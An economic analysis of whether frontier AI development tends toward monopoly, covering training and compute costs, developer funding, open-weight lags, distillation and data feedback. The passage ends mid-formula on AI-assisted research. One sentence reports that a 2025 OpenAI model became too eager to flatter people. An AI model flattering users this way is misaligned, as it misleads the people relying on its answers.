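Boeing and Airbus also have long queues of customers, but a new airliner takes eight years or more to develop. A cloud company can buy the same processors as its rivals and open a data centre much sooner. SpaceX, which bought the AI developer xAI, has 3 percent of the cloud market, and the AI developer Anthropic and the data-centre company CoreWeave have 2 percent each. John Dinsdale of Synergy expects that many of the newcomers will struggle to make a profit and that some will merge.

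The shortage cannot be the main reason there are three leaders, because there were already three in 2021. The leaders' other businesses probably matter more. Google's cloud division lost money every year until 2023, and advertising profits covered the losses. Google also needed data centres for its own services, just as Samsung needs memory for its phones.

### What one or two leaders seem to require

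High capital costs alone seem to leave an industry with a few leaders. The industries that narrowed to one or two firms also had at least one feature that ordinary DRAM and cloud computing lack.

Airliners and EUV machines sell in very small numbers, so each extra supplier adds a lot to the development cost per unit. If a product costs $10 billion to develop and the market will buy 1,000 units, going from two equal suppliers to three raises that cost from $20 million per unit to $30 million. If the market will buy 10 billion units, the cost per unit rises from $2 to $3. These costs matter in proportion to the product's price, so a high price can make up for low volume. But even EUV machines were hardly expensive enough to support two suppliers.

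Foundries process millions of wafers, so low production volume cannot explain TSMC's lead. A DRAM maker with spare capacity can sell to a competitor's customers at short notice, but a rival foundry cannot do the same with TSMC's customers because their chips are designed for TSMC's process.

EUV also became the only practical way to print the finest patterns after Nikon and Canon had stopped working on it. To return, either company would have had to repeat years of development while ASML was already learning in its customers' factories. No DRAM leader has been without competitors in this way, because at least two rivals have followed it into each new generation.

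Five hand-picked industries cannot prove that these conditions are necessary, and the conditions overlap. EUV had both small numbers and a single technical path, so its history cannot show whether either alone would have been enough. Cloud computing has some lock-in but has not narrowed to one or two firms, which suggests that lock-in matters most when a supplier has to win a customer's whole design at once.

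## Frontier AI, 2020 to 2026: what it costs to stay in the race

OpenAI's 2019 language model, GPT-2, cost about $43,000 to train. Grogan's *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) gives estimates of $4 million to $5 million for GPT-3 in 2020, $60 million to $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023, and about $500 million for GPT-4.5 in early 2025. The cost of training OpenAI's largest model therefore doubled thirteen times in six years, while the cost of a leading-edge chip plant took more than half a century to double twelve times.

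Several economists and lawyers concluded from costs like these that the field would narrow. At the end of 2026 it still had three or four leaders, probably because buyers' spending had grown even faster than training costs and investors were willing to cover the losses.

### How compute buys a better model

Developers spend so much because they know roughly what they will get for it. A scaling law describes how a model's performance improves with the compute (computing power) used to train it. The relation is a power law, so each further improvement takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took. Suppose a model's error falls in proportion to C^(−0.05), where C is the training compute. Ten times the compute then cuts the error by 11 percent, and halving the error takes about a million times the compute.

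Korinek and Vipra (2024) point out in *Concentrating Intelligence* that this regularity makes investment less risky. Lithography companies had no such guide when they chose which machine to develop next. An AI developer that raised its budget could expect a better model, and Sutton's theory predicts that firms in this situation will keep raising their sunk costs. Over 15 years, developers increased the compute in frontier models about 4.1-fold a year. Spending grew more slowly, at about 3.1-fold a year, because chips became cheaper.

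### The natural-monopoly debate

The legal scholar Tejas Narechania set out the argument that machine learning tends toward monopoly in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022). Training takes a lot of computing and answering a query takes little, so the average cost per query falls as a model gets more users. In a passage that Goldstein and Salib quote, Narechania conceded that the fixed cost of software was small next to that of a power plant and grid, so competition between software companies wasted less. That point was fair when GPT-3 was the best-known model, but it is harder to defend now that the industry signs contracts for hundreds of billions of dollars of computing.

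Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra gave a similar warning in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, first circulated in 2023. At the time, OpenAI's products and Microsoft's versions of them took 69 percent of spending on generative AI. In the paper's April 2024 draft, only Google's Gemini Ultra matched GPT-4 on a broad test of knowledge. Both scored about 90 percent, and the next model, from France's Mistral, scored 81 percent.

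That gap closed within months. By November 2024, Korinek and Vipra counted 16 developers with a model better than the original GPT-4. They used a public ranking in which people compare two models' answers without a fixed answer key, and which turns a difference of Δ points into a probability that the higher-ranked model wins:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400)).

OpenAI's best model led Google's by 37 points, so it won about 55 percent of the time against Google's model and about 58 percent against the fourth-placed model, from Anthropic. With products this similar, many observers thought prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Korinek and Vipra compared this to a price war in which no firm recovers its sunk costs, though they still expected rising fixed costs to favour concentration later.

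In *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market* (RAND, 2024), Jon Schmid, Tobias Sytsma and Anton Shenk examined whether the market has the conditions for a natural monopoly. Goldstein and Salib object that all this work came too early to account for newer training methods and cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A more basic problem is that people in this debate often mean different things by the cost of AI.

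### Four costs that people confuse

*Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* puts the cost of the final training run, which produces the model a company releases, at roughly $1.5 billion for a frontier model in 2026. Outsiders can only estimate such figures, and the estimates change a lot. In April 2024 Korinek and Vipra cited an estimate from the research group Epoch AI of $630 million for Google's Gemini, about three quarters of it for compute. Seven months later they cited a newer Epoch AI estimate that put the compute at $130 million, down from about $470 million.

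Developers use research compute for trial models, failed runs and experiments with new methods. Estimates of the final run usually leave it out. Research compute matters more as developers improve models in ways other than making the main run larger. GPT-5, for example, needed less compute for its initial training than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI got more out of the later stages. Grogan concludes that a frontier model no longer requires a huge initial run. Even if that is right, developers' total spending on compute has kept rising.

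Serving users, or inference, means running the finished model to answer their requests. This cost grows with use.

Data centres house the chips for training, research and serving. A company that rents computing already pays for the data centre through its compute bill, so adding the cost of the data centre to that bill counts the same chips twice.

Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 and took in $16.3 billion of revenue, according to figures from its share-sale prospectus reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, notes that the compute figure includes training new models as well as serving customers.

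*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own capital spending came to only $482 million in those six months, because other companies own nearly all the data centres it uses. But by early November it had committed to pay about $895 billion, almost all of it for compute and infrastructure. Of that, $69.8 billion falls due by September 2027 and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). The rest runs until 2045. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports $150 billion to $175 billion of expected compute payments outside that total.

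| Cost | What makes it grow | Recent figure |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | The developer's choice of a larger run | About $1.5 billion for a frontier model in 2026 |
| Research compute | The number and size of experiments | Part of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for half a year |
| Serving users | Use of the model | Another part of the same bill |
| Data centres | All of the above | Anthropic's commitments of $447.5 billion by the end of 2030 |

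### The $19 billion training run

The essay by tmychow that compared AI developers with chip foundries also projected that a training run in 2028 would cost $19 billion, about 300 times as much as GPT-4. It multiplied an estimate of $63 million for GPT-4 by the growth in physical compute, which was about tenfold from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 and would be another thirtyfold by 2028 at the same pace.

The essay then estimated the cost of the data centre for such a run. If a data centre lasts four years and a run takes three months, it can do 16 runs. Assuming the combined cost of those runs has to cover the data centre, the data centre would cost 16 × $19 billion, or $304 billion. The same method gives $1 billion for GPT-4's data centre, about four times the price of its chips. A data centre that xAI built in Atlanta had cost only about twice as much as its chips, so the essay halved the $304 billion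 to get a lower estimate of $152 billion.

Even the lower figure would have used up all of Microsoft's cash and a year of its free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment). The essay concluded that large technology companies could not keep paying for several frontier developers, and that most of those developers would fail if the scaling laws held.

So far, training runs have cost less than this projection implies. On the essay's path, a run would cost about $2 billion in early 2026, compared with the estimate of $1.5 billion for that year, and over $6 billion in early 2027. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* found that the cost grew by a factor of 2.4 a year. If that trend continues, a run in 2028 will cost under $9 billion. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also predicted too steep a rise. According to Grogan, Amodei forecast in April 2024 that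 a run would cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2025 or 2026.

Spending on data centres has been much less restrained. Anthropic alone has committed to spend more by 2030 than the essay's upper figure. The two amounts are not directly comparable, because the essay's figure is the cost of building one data centre for one training run in 2028, while Anthropic's payments cover several years of computing for every purpose. The essay was too pessimistic about money largely because it assumed that training runs would have to cover the cost of the whole data centre, when developers also use their chips to serve paying customers. The large cloud companies are still building, and their capital spending is on course to almost double in 2026.

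### Comparing the cost with the market

Goldstein and Salib think that people who warn of monopoly are wrong to focus on the size of the fixed cost alone, because it keeps rivals out only if it is large compared with what customers will spend. They estimate that GPT-5 cost perhaps $1 billion to train and that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on serving its users, while its revenue exceeded $10 billion. Spending $1 billion to enter a market of this size should not deter a rich competitor. They add that even high fixed costs do not necessarily create a monopoly, since once one factory is full, a second company may be able to build the next one just as cheaply. Airlines and power plants also looked like natural monopolies at first.

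Their numbers come from different years. The estimate for serving users relies on a report from July 2024, while the revenue is for 2025. OpenAI's accounts for 2025 have since become public through the journalist Ed Zitron, as capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, recounts. They put revenue at $13.1 billion, close to what Goldstein and Salib expected, but costs at $34 billion. The table compares their example with those accounts and with Anthropic's third quarter of 2026:

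| | Final training run as a share of revenue | All costs as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Goldstein and Salib's example | 10% | 60% (training and serving only) |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 8% | 260% |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | 2% | 103% |

The middle column uses $1 billion for OpenAI and assumes that Anthropic trains one $1.5 billion model a year. If Anthropic trained four, the share would rise to 9 percent. By this measure, Goldstein and Salib were right, and their argument has become stronger as revenue has grown.

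The last column is less favourable to them. OpenAI's costs in 2025 were more than five times the $6 billion in their example. They acknowledge that frontier companies lose money, and attribute this mainly to investment in research and growth. Much of the research budget still belongs in the capital threshold, because it is not a one-time investment. A developer that stopped its research would soon fall behind the frontier, as GlobalFoundries did in chips.

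Anthropic's results show that a developer can nearly cover all of these costs. In early 2025, its revenue was about 40 cents for every dollar it spent on compute. By the second quarter of 2026, that had risen to $2.08, and the company made an operating profit of $974 million, its only one in seven quarters. The higher ratio also suggests that the price war of 2024 had eased, because customers were paying about twice what the compute cost, even if all of it was used to serve them.

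Anthropic went from a profit to an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, even though its revenue rose 47 percent to $17 billion. The company attributed the loss to $5 billion of short-term computing and $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts and discounts had also taken about $600 million off revenue since the second quarter.

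Anthropic pays much more for short-term computing than for computing it books years ahead. A developer that can promise a supplier hundreds of billions of dollars therefore gets its chips more cheaply than one that cannot. The cost of a training run does not reflect this barrier to entry.

### How many developers can the market pay for?

In the simple entry model, a market has room for about √(S/F) firms, where S is what buyers spend and F is each firm's fixed cost. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came to $68 billion at an annual rate. Goldstein and Salib cite a report that OpenAI had passed $25 billion a year by March. Together, these revenues suggest an S of almost $100 billion, and the real figure must be higher because it includes spending on Google and other firms.

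F is harder to estimate. The lowest reasonable figure is $1.5 billion, for a single training run a year. A higher estimate comes from Anthropic's expenses for the first nine months of 2026, which imply that it spent at least $8.3 billion on compute in the third quarter, or $33 billion a year. F would be about $10 billion if 30 percent of this went into research and training, and about $25 billion if 75 percent did. Salaries would add to both of these figures.

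| Fixed cost per developer, per year | Firms if buyers spend $100 billion | Firms if buyers spend $400 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $1.5 billion | 8 | 16 |
| $10 billion | 3 | 6 |
| $25 billion | 2 | 4 |

The natural-monopoly debate is largely about which row is right. Counting only the training run leaves room for eight developers, while counting most of the compute leaves room for two. The actual number of leaders, three or four, fits the middle row best, but this is weak evidence because the 30 percent figure is only a guess.

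The last column assumes that F stays the same while the market quadruples. If developers raise F in step with buyers' spending, the market has room for the same number of firms at any size. With f for the share of all buyers' spending that each firm puts into fixed costs, the formula becomes

N = 1/√f.

A share of 10 percent leaves room for three firms and a share of 25 percent for two.

Anthropic's accounts give mixed evidence on whether this is happening. Its compute bill fell from about 250 percent of revenue in early 2025 to 48 percent in the second quarter of 2026, because revenue grew much faster than cost. The share stopped falling in the third quarter, when it was at least 49 percent, partly because of the high price of short-term computing. Payments due in the year to September 2027 total $69.8 billion, slightly more than Anthropic's annual revenue at its latest rate. The company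 is plainly raising its spending because it expects a larger market, but some of the new capacity will serve customers, and that portion is not part of F.

The model leaves out several things that matter here. It assumes that products are identical, that competition is mild, and that every firm has to recover F from this market. The last assumption is not true of Google or Meta.

Timing may be the most serious omission. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year, so investors are paying for the market they expect later. If they expect buyers to spend $400 billion, they may fund four developers with fixed costs of $25 billion each, even though today's market could support only two. All four could lose money for years without anyone having made a mistake. If the market then turned out smaller than expected, some would have to leave, as memory makers did after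 building too many fabs.

### Who pays for the race

Developers get their money from different places, and some of it is more patient than the rest:

| Developer | Main sources of money besides its own customers |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft, then a $110 billion round in February 2026 that included Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank |
| Anthropic | Amazon, Google and other private investors, then public shareholders from November 2026 |
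| Google DeepMind | Google's other businesses |
| xAI | SpaceX, its parent company |
| Meta | Advertising on its social networks |
| Mistral | Microsoft, Nvidia, Samsung and others |

Chip and cloud companies have an unusual reason to invest in AI developers, because the developers spend much of the money on the investors' products. Amazon had put $8 billion into Anthropic by late 2024, and Anthropic buys Amazon's chips and cloud services. Payments to Microsoft made up close to half of OpenAI's costs in 2025. This is the reverse of ASML's case, where customers funded their supplier.

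Grogan calls this a circular economy and argues that it inflated both training costs and valuations. A cloud company that invests in a developer profits when the developer spends more on computing, whereas an ordinary investor wants it to spend less. The incentive is real, but the argument has become less convincing since Grogan made it in March 2026. Most of Anthropic's revenue now comes from customers who pay for what they use, and its operations generated $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of the year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Grogan's description fits OpenAI better, since its costs in 2025 were 2.6 times its revenue.

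A chip supplier also has reason to keep several developers in business, since it would have less bargaining power with only one buyer. In October 2024 OpenAI asked its new investors not to fund its rivals, but Amazon, already one of Anthropic's main backers, joined OpenAI's 2026 funding round. This kind of investment helps keep the market from narrowing to one firm, much as launch aid from European governments did in airliners.

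But many of these suppliers are also competitors. Anthropic has promised $121.3 billion to Google's cloud business, and Google makes the rival Gemini models. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a reported contract under which Anthropic pays xAI $1.25 billion a month for computing. In 2024 the UK's competition authority warned that companies controlling essential inputs might restrict rivals' access to them, but so far these companies have mostly chosen to sell. Anthropic's investors also have limited control over it. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), its strategic business partners hold most of a separate class of non-voting shares.

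Parent companies with other income can wait longest for AI to become profitable. Google can pay for its models from its other businesses, as it did for its cloud division until 2023, and it can borrow or sell shares. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reports that Google planned to raise $80 billion for AI. Samsung and Intel have similarly used income from other businesses to stay at the leading edge of chipmaking. A parent company can lose patience, but it does not need to persuade new investors every year.

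Public shareholders are the newest source of funding. SpaceX listed its shares in June 2026, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects OpenAI to follow in 2027. Anthropic's listing came at a bad time, because technology shares fell at the end of October as investors worried about spending on AI. On 5 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5 percent, to about 12 percent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026).

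Anthropic went ahead two weeks later with the largest share offering on record, raising about $81 billion according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Investors were evidently still interested in the company with the fastest-growing revenue. It is less clear whether they would have invested as much in a weaker developer, and that question bears more directly on how many developers will survive.

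A longer slump would be more dangerous because developers cannot easily cut their spending. Tully examined seven of Anthropic's contracts, worth $630 billion, and found that the company could not cancel 70 percent of that amount. At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to cover the next year's payments twice. From October 2027 to the end of 2030, the payments average about $116 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue would have to grow by about 70 percent from its latest rate to match those payments.

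### Who left and who arrived

Three start-ups gave up much of their independence in 2024. In March Microsoft hired the founders of Inflection and most of its staff, and paid $650 million to license its technology. Inflection's model had ranked fourth in Korinek and Vipra's comparison a month earlier. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, which was building models that could operate software, and Google made one with Character AI, known for its chatbots. The rising cost of each new model is a likely reason for the deals, which also gave the buyers skilled staff without a formal takeover. Antitrust authorities looked into whether the Inflection deal was a takeover in disguise.

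The cloud companies that absorbed these teams were already among the richest in the field, and the exits strengthened them further. An AI start-up that stops training its own models can build products on someone else's, much as chipmakers without fabs use foundries, but it may have little left to sell once its researchers have gone.

New developers have also reached the frontier quickly. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and 17 months later it released a model that ranked third in the world. Korinek and Vipra took this as evidence that anyone willing to spend enough could enter. Staying at the frontier has been harder. xAI's place in the leading group is now doubtful, and its reported contract with Anthropic suggests that it has more computing than it can use profitably on its own models. A company whose models fall behind can still sell its surplus computing, whereas Lockheed had nothing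 comparable to sell when airlines stopped ordering the L-1011.

Venture capital funds have kept more start-ups in the race than the market may be able to support. The investment firm Sequoia backed seven AI developers, including OpenAI and xAI, and Andreessen Horowitz backed six. tmychow regards this as indecision, since most of the investments would become worthless if the industry consolidated. But buying a share of several developers is sensible for an investor who cannot tell which will win, and it delays the start-ups' exit from the market that the entry model predicts.

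Other developers have stayed in business somewhat behind the leaders. Meta gave away its Llama models because it earns its money from advertising. In November 2024 its best model was 73 points behind OpenAI's in the public ranking, which means it would still have won about 40 percent of comparisons between the two. In October 2026 Mistral released a trillion-parameter model that anyone could download, as The Next Web reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. Amazon followed in December with Ergo, which passed 65 percent of tasks on Amazon's own coding test, compared with 85 percent for one of Anthropic's best models, but at a tenth of the cost, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026).

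## Frontier AI, 2022 to 2026: does a lead build on itself or leak away?

Lockheed's costs fell as it built more planes. If AI developers learn from experience in a similar way, one that is a few months ahead could pull away even from rivals that have the money to keep competing and spend just as much. No developer has done so yet. Goldstein and Salib point out that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have each had a plausible claim to the best model in the past few years.

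### What could work like a learning curve

User data is the most familiar way a lead might build on itself. A developer can train its next model on the questions, corrections and ratings it collects from chatbot users. A popular model could then improve faster and attract more users.

Developers also get better at building training environments. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. Engineers have to write the tasks, build the virtual workplace where the model attempts them, and write software that checks the results. They can reuse much of this work for the next model.

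Running models for hundreds of millions of people is the closest match to Wright's learning curve, because it gives engineers practice at getting more answers out of each chip. That practice lowers the cost of each answer but does little to improve its quality.

Developers also use their models in AI research to write code, run experiments and look for better training methods, so a better model helps them build its successor.

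A newcomer lacks the customers it needs to collect user data and operate at large scale. But a well-funded newcomer can hire engineers to build training environments and pay to use a rival's model in its research. AI developers also lose less know-how than Lockheed did when staff leave, because their code and trained models remain.

### Why followers can stay close

Goldstein and Salib argue that a company slightly behind the frontier can compete cheaply. Because performance follows a power law, a developer with much less compute gets a model that is only somewhat worse. The compute needed for a given level of performance also keeps falling. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which they cite, estimates that it halves every eight months. If the cost of laying track had fallen that fast, they say, a second railway could soon have competed with the first.

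A simple calculation turns a gap in compute into months. Effective compute is raw compute multiplied by the gains from better methods. If the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, a follower with 1/k as much is behind by

lag = 12 · ln k / ln g months.

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses annual growth of fivefold in raw compute and 2.8-fold from better methods, so effective compute grows 14-fold a year (g = 14). At that rate, a follower with a third of the leader's effective compute is 5 months behind, and one with a tenth is about 10 months behind. The lag will grow unless the follower's spending rises as fast as the leader's, which is about 3.6-fold a year on the same figures.

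Goldstein and Salib's main example is the Chinese company DeepSeek. In late 2024 it published a model that was well ahead of the original GPT-4, and reported a training cost of just over $5 million, compared with more than $100 million for GPT-4. If costs had followed the trend of halving every eight months, matching GPT-4 would still have cost about $16 million by then, so DeepSeek's reported cost was below the trend. Critics replied that its figure leaves out the research needed to design such a cheap model. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure leaves out research too, and that others can now copy DeepSeek's method. Their defence of the comparison is fair, but a follower that wants to match the next model still has to pay for a research team.

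### How far behind are open-weight models?

Most fast followers publish their models' weights, so outsiders can test the models and measure directly how far they lag behind the leaders. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports that in 2024 Epoch AI put the lag at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts it at less than a year and says it has shrunk since January 2025.

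The most recent figures come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports that the institute found in July 2026 that the best open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months in its tests between January and September 2025. These tests cover cybersecurity, and the lag may differ in other kinds of work.

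A shorter lag does not always mean a smaller difference in what the models can do, because the frontier may be moving faster. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, in hours of skilled human work. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks. On that trend, a model four to seven months behind can handle tasks about a quarter to half as long as the leader can.

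A leader also has little time to charge high prices for any particular ability. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, six months after a model first reaches a score, reaching it costs about 28 percent as much. Some costs have fallen much faster. The cost of scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test fell 750-fold in under 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

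Leaders cause part of this fall in prices themselves. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which was more capable than its earlier o3 model and cost an eighth as much per word of input. Falling prices are therefore a sign of strong competition, but they can't be used to tell which firm is winning.

Still, followers charge much less than the leaders. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites one developer's estimate that an hour of assisted coding costs about $10 on a leading American model and less than 50 cents on DeepSeek. The paper finds that the capability gap remains narrow and that closed models are not visibly pulling away.

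### How findings reach rivals

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. A follower sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This saves much of the trial and error of reinforcement learning, because the follower's model learns from worked solutions instead of having to find them. It is also cheap. If the stronger model costs $10 per million tokens (short pieces of text), a million answers of 2,000 tokens each cost $20,000.

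Developers usually forbid rivals to distil their models, and they can hide a model's reasoning or block suspicious accounts. A rival also needs a decent model of its own to start with. It can distil only models it can access, so distillation helps it catch up with the leader but not overtake it.

Staff take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic, and the 2024 deals for Inflection, Adept and Character AI moved teams to larger companies. A recruit who knows which experiments failed can save a new employer from repeating them. Companies rarely publish their failures, so hiring from a rival is valuable, but that value is hard to measure.

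Other findings leak because companies publish them. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and described it in a 2017 paper. Google had more money and computing power than almost anyone, but OpenAI and Anthropic used the design to overtake it.

A leak helps rivals more when more of the leader's advantage is secret. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) separates the effects of scale, methods all developers share, and methods one developer keeps private. It finds that private methods matter less for advancing the frontier than for building small, efficient models. A rival that learned all of a leader's secrets would therefore still need a lot of compute to match the leader's best model. Among smaller models, private methods contribute as much to efficiency as shared ones, so DeepSeek's low costs may be harder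 to copy than Goldstein and Salib suggest.

### When user data would tip the market

Goldstein and Salib also doubt that popular models will improve faster because of their users. Until late 2024, developers improved models mainly by training them on more human text, and conversations with users could supply some of it. Reinforcement learning has since become the main method. It works best on problems with answers that software can check, such as mathematics and programming, so developers need good problems and environments more than conversations. Training too heavily on users' preferences can even do harm, as in 2025, when OpenAI had to deal with a model that had become too eager to flatter people.

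They acknowledge this could change. A model learning an electrician's job might have to watch through a camera and tell a person what to do. But the developer might then pay people to take part, and a rival with few customers could do the same.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, reach a less reassuring conclusion from a model in which better products attract more users, who supply data that improves the product. The data also becomes outdated as people start asking different questions. If Q is the use of a firm's model and D is its stock of useful data, the stock changes at the rate

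ηQ − μD,

where η is the useful data gained per unit of use and μ is the share that goes out of date each year. At a constant level of use, the stock settles at ηQ/μ. Lockheed's stock of experience behaved in much the same way.

In the model, a firm whose AI is 10 percent more capable than a rival's sells about 27 percent more at the same price. Whether this advantage grows depends on the ratio η/μ. In simulations with four firms, a 10 percent head start in data fades if the ratio is below about 1.5, and the firms end up with equal market shares. Above that, the leader's advantage keeps growing and the market approaches a monopoly.

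Zhang and Zhang set the ratio at 1.2 in their main case, and a 25 percent increase from there would be enough to tip the market. But they chose 1.2 because it was below the threshold and did not measure it in any real company, so it does not show how close the AI industry is to tipping. They expect newer training methods, including training on model-generated data, to raise the ratio. Goldstein and Salib's argument suggests the opposite, because a developer can generate such data without any users.

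The model is also internally inconsistent. Its assumption that a firm's technology loses value faster the further the firm falls behind should widen the gap between firms. But Zhang and Zhang treat this penalty as a force that keeps firms together when they derive the condition for tipping. In another of their simulations, one firm becomes better at research and takes nearly the whole market within five years, with no change in the data ratio. Data feedback can tip a market in principle, but 1.5 is not a reliable estimate of the tipping point.

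Some of what companies learn by using a model does not reach its developer. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies companies that build products, such as the coding tool Cursor, on other companies' models. These companies learn a model's strengths and weaknesses and how to adapt it. That experience gives them a reason to stay with the model, but a much weaker one if it also helps them use a rival's.

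### Methods that pay off only at large scale

Goldstein and Salib's case for fast followers assumes that better methods help small developers about as much as large ones. In the 2024 estimate behind their eight-month figure, hardly any methods worked better at larger scale, which supported this assumption. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested it in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and reached a different conclusion.

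They trained small language models with and without improvements made since 2017, and measured how much extra compute a model needed to reach the same performance without them. The improvements they tested saved less than tenfold in total. They then compared the transformer with the LSTM, the older design it replaced, in models of different sizes. The saving from the transformer was much greater at larger scale:

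| Scale of the comparison | Compute saved by using a transformer |
|---|---|
| Smaller experiments | 8-fold |
| Larger experiments | 29-fold |
| Typical models of 2017 (extrapolated) | 77-fold |
| Typical models of 2023 (extrapolated, for an early type of transformer) | 352-fold |

Adding other improvements brings the total saving to about 3,360-fold at the scale of 2023. The transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data together account for 88 percent of that saving, measured on a logarithmic scale. At small scale, the saving from all the known improvements together was less than 100-fold.

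The larger figures depend on a long extrapolation. The biggest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, while frontier models have many billions. An older design might also have done better if it had been tuned as carefully as the transformer. The study stops in 2023, before reinforcement learning became the main way to improve models.

If the finding holds, developers with the most compute save more from each new method and are more likely to discover methods that look useless in a small test. But a fast follower like DeepSeek also has enough compute to benefit from these methods, while a university laboratory mostly does not. At the price assumed in *Meek Models*, $5 million buys about 40 times the compute of the typical 2023 model in the table. The finding therefore favours a small group of well-funded developers, but it does little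 to help one of them pull away from the others.

### Do the gaps close in the end?

*Meek Models* makes the opposite case, that even a developer with a tiny fixed budget will eventually come close to the frontier. It compares a leader whose spending grows every year with a "meek" developer that always spends $1,000 on training. Both benefit from better chips and better methods. The gap in their models' prediction error after t years is

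A · [(a · h)^t · C]^(−α) − A · [(i · a · h)^t · C]^(−α),

where C is the compute both start with, h is the yearly improvement in chips (1.4-fold), a is the improvement in methods (2.8-fold) and i is the growth in the leader's spending (3.6-fold). A and α come from a scaling law, with α equal to 0.155. Each extra unit of compute helps less than the last, so the leader eventually has little left to gain. The gap peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks.

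The calculation assumes that better methods help both developers equally, which the later experiments put in doubt. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite rates of improvement of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. The last column of this table repeats the calculation with those rates:

| Years from the start | Leader's spending on training | Gap in error, same progress for both | Gap in error, slower progress for the small developer |
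|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 15 | $195 billion | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| 20 | $110 trillion | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The gap still closes, but it takes about twenty years to shrink to the size that the original calculation gives after ten. The leader's spending would also reach $110 trillion, about what the whole world produces in a year, so its growth would have to slow long before then. The small developer would therefore catch up on compute sooner than the table implies.

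The evidence in *Meek Models* itself is mixed. The best models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens were catching up with the best models at any price, but among models with about 7 billion parameters, the gap seemed steady or growing.

Whether a shrinking gap in error matters depends on what customers need. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that the gap always closes on a measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. On a measure without a limit, such as the length of task a model can complete, the gap usually stays or grows.

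Suppose a model fails a task if it gets any step wrong, and each step goes wrong with a small probability ε. The model then has an even chance of completing a task of about 0.69/ε steps. At those odds, a leader with an error rate of 0.1 percent can complete 693 steps, and a follower with 0.2 percent can complete 347. If both cut their error rates to a tenth, the difference in error rate shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01 percentage points, but the difference in task length grows tenfold, with the leader now completing 6,931 steps and the follower 3,466.

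Fogelson and colleagues compare two software engineers. One checks the AI's work every few hours and wants each piece to be correct, so a cheap model will soon be good enough for them. The other wants to hand over the longest possible project and will keep paying for the best model. If most spending comes from customers like the second, a lead of a few months is worth a lot of money, even when rivals score nearly as well on ordinary tests.

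### When AI helps to build its successor

The older industries had nothing quite like AI-assisted AI research. Computers help engineers design chips, but TSMC's rivals can buy computers that contain TSMC's chips. An AI developer can use its best model for months before anyone else can, which could turn a lead in models into a lead in research.

Cunningham and colleagues ask when this feedback would make progress speed up by itself, even if developers added no more staff or computing power. With e₁, e₂ and e₃ as percentage responses to a 1 percent change, they require

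e₁ + e₂ · e₃ > 1.

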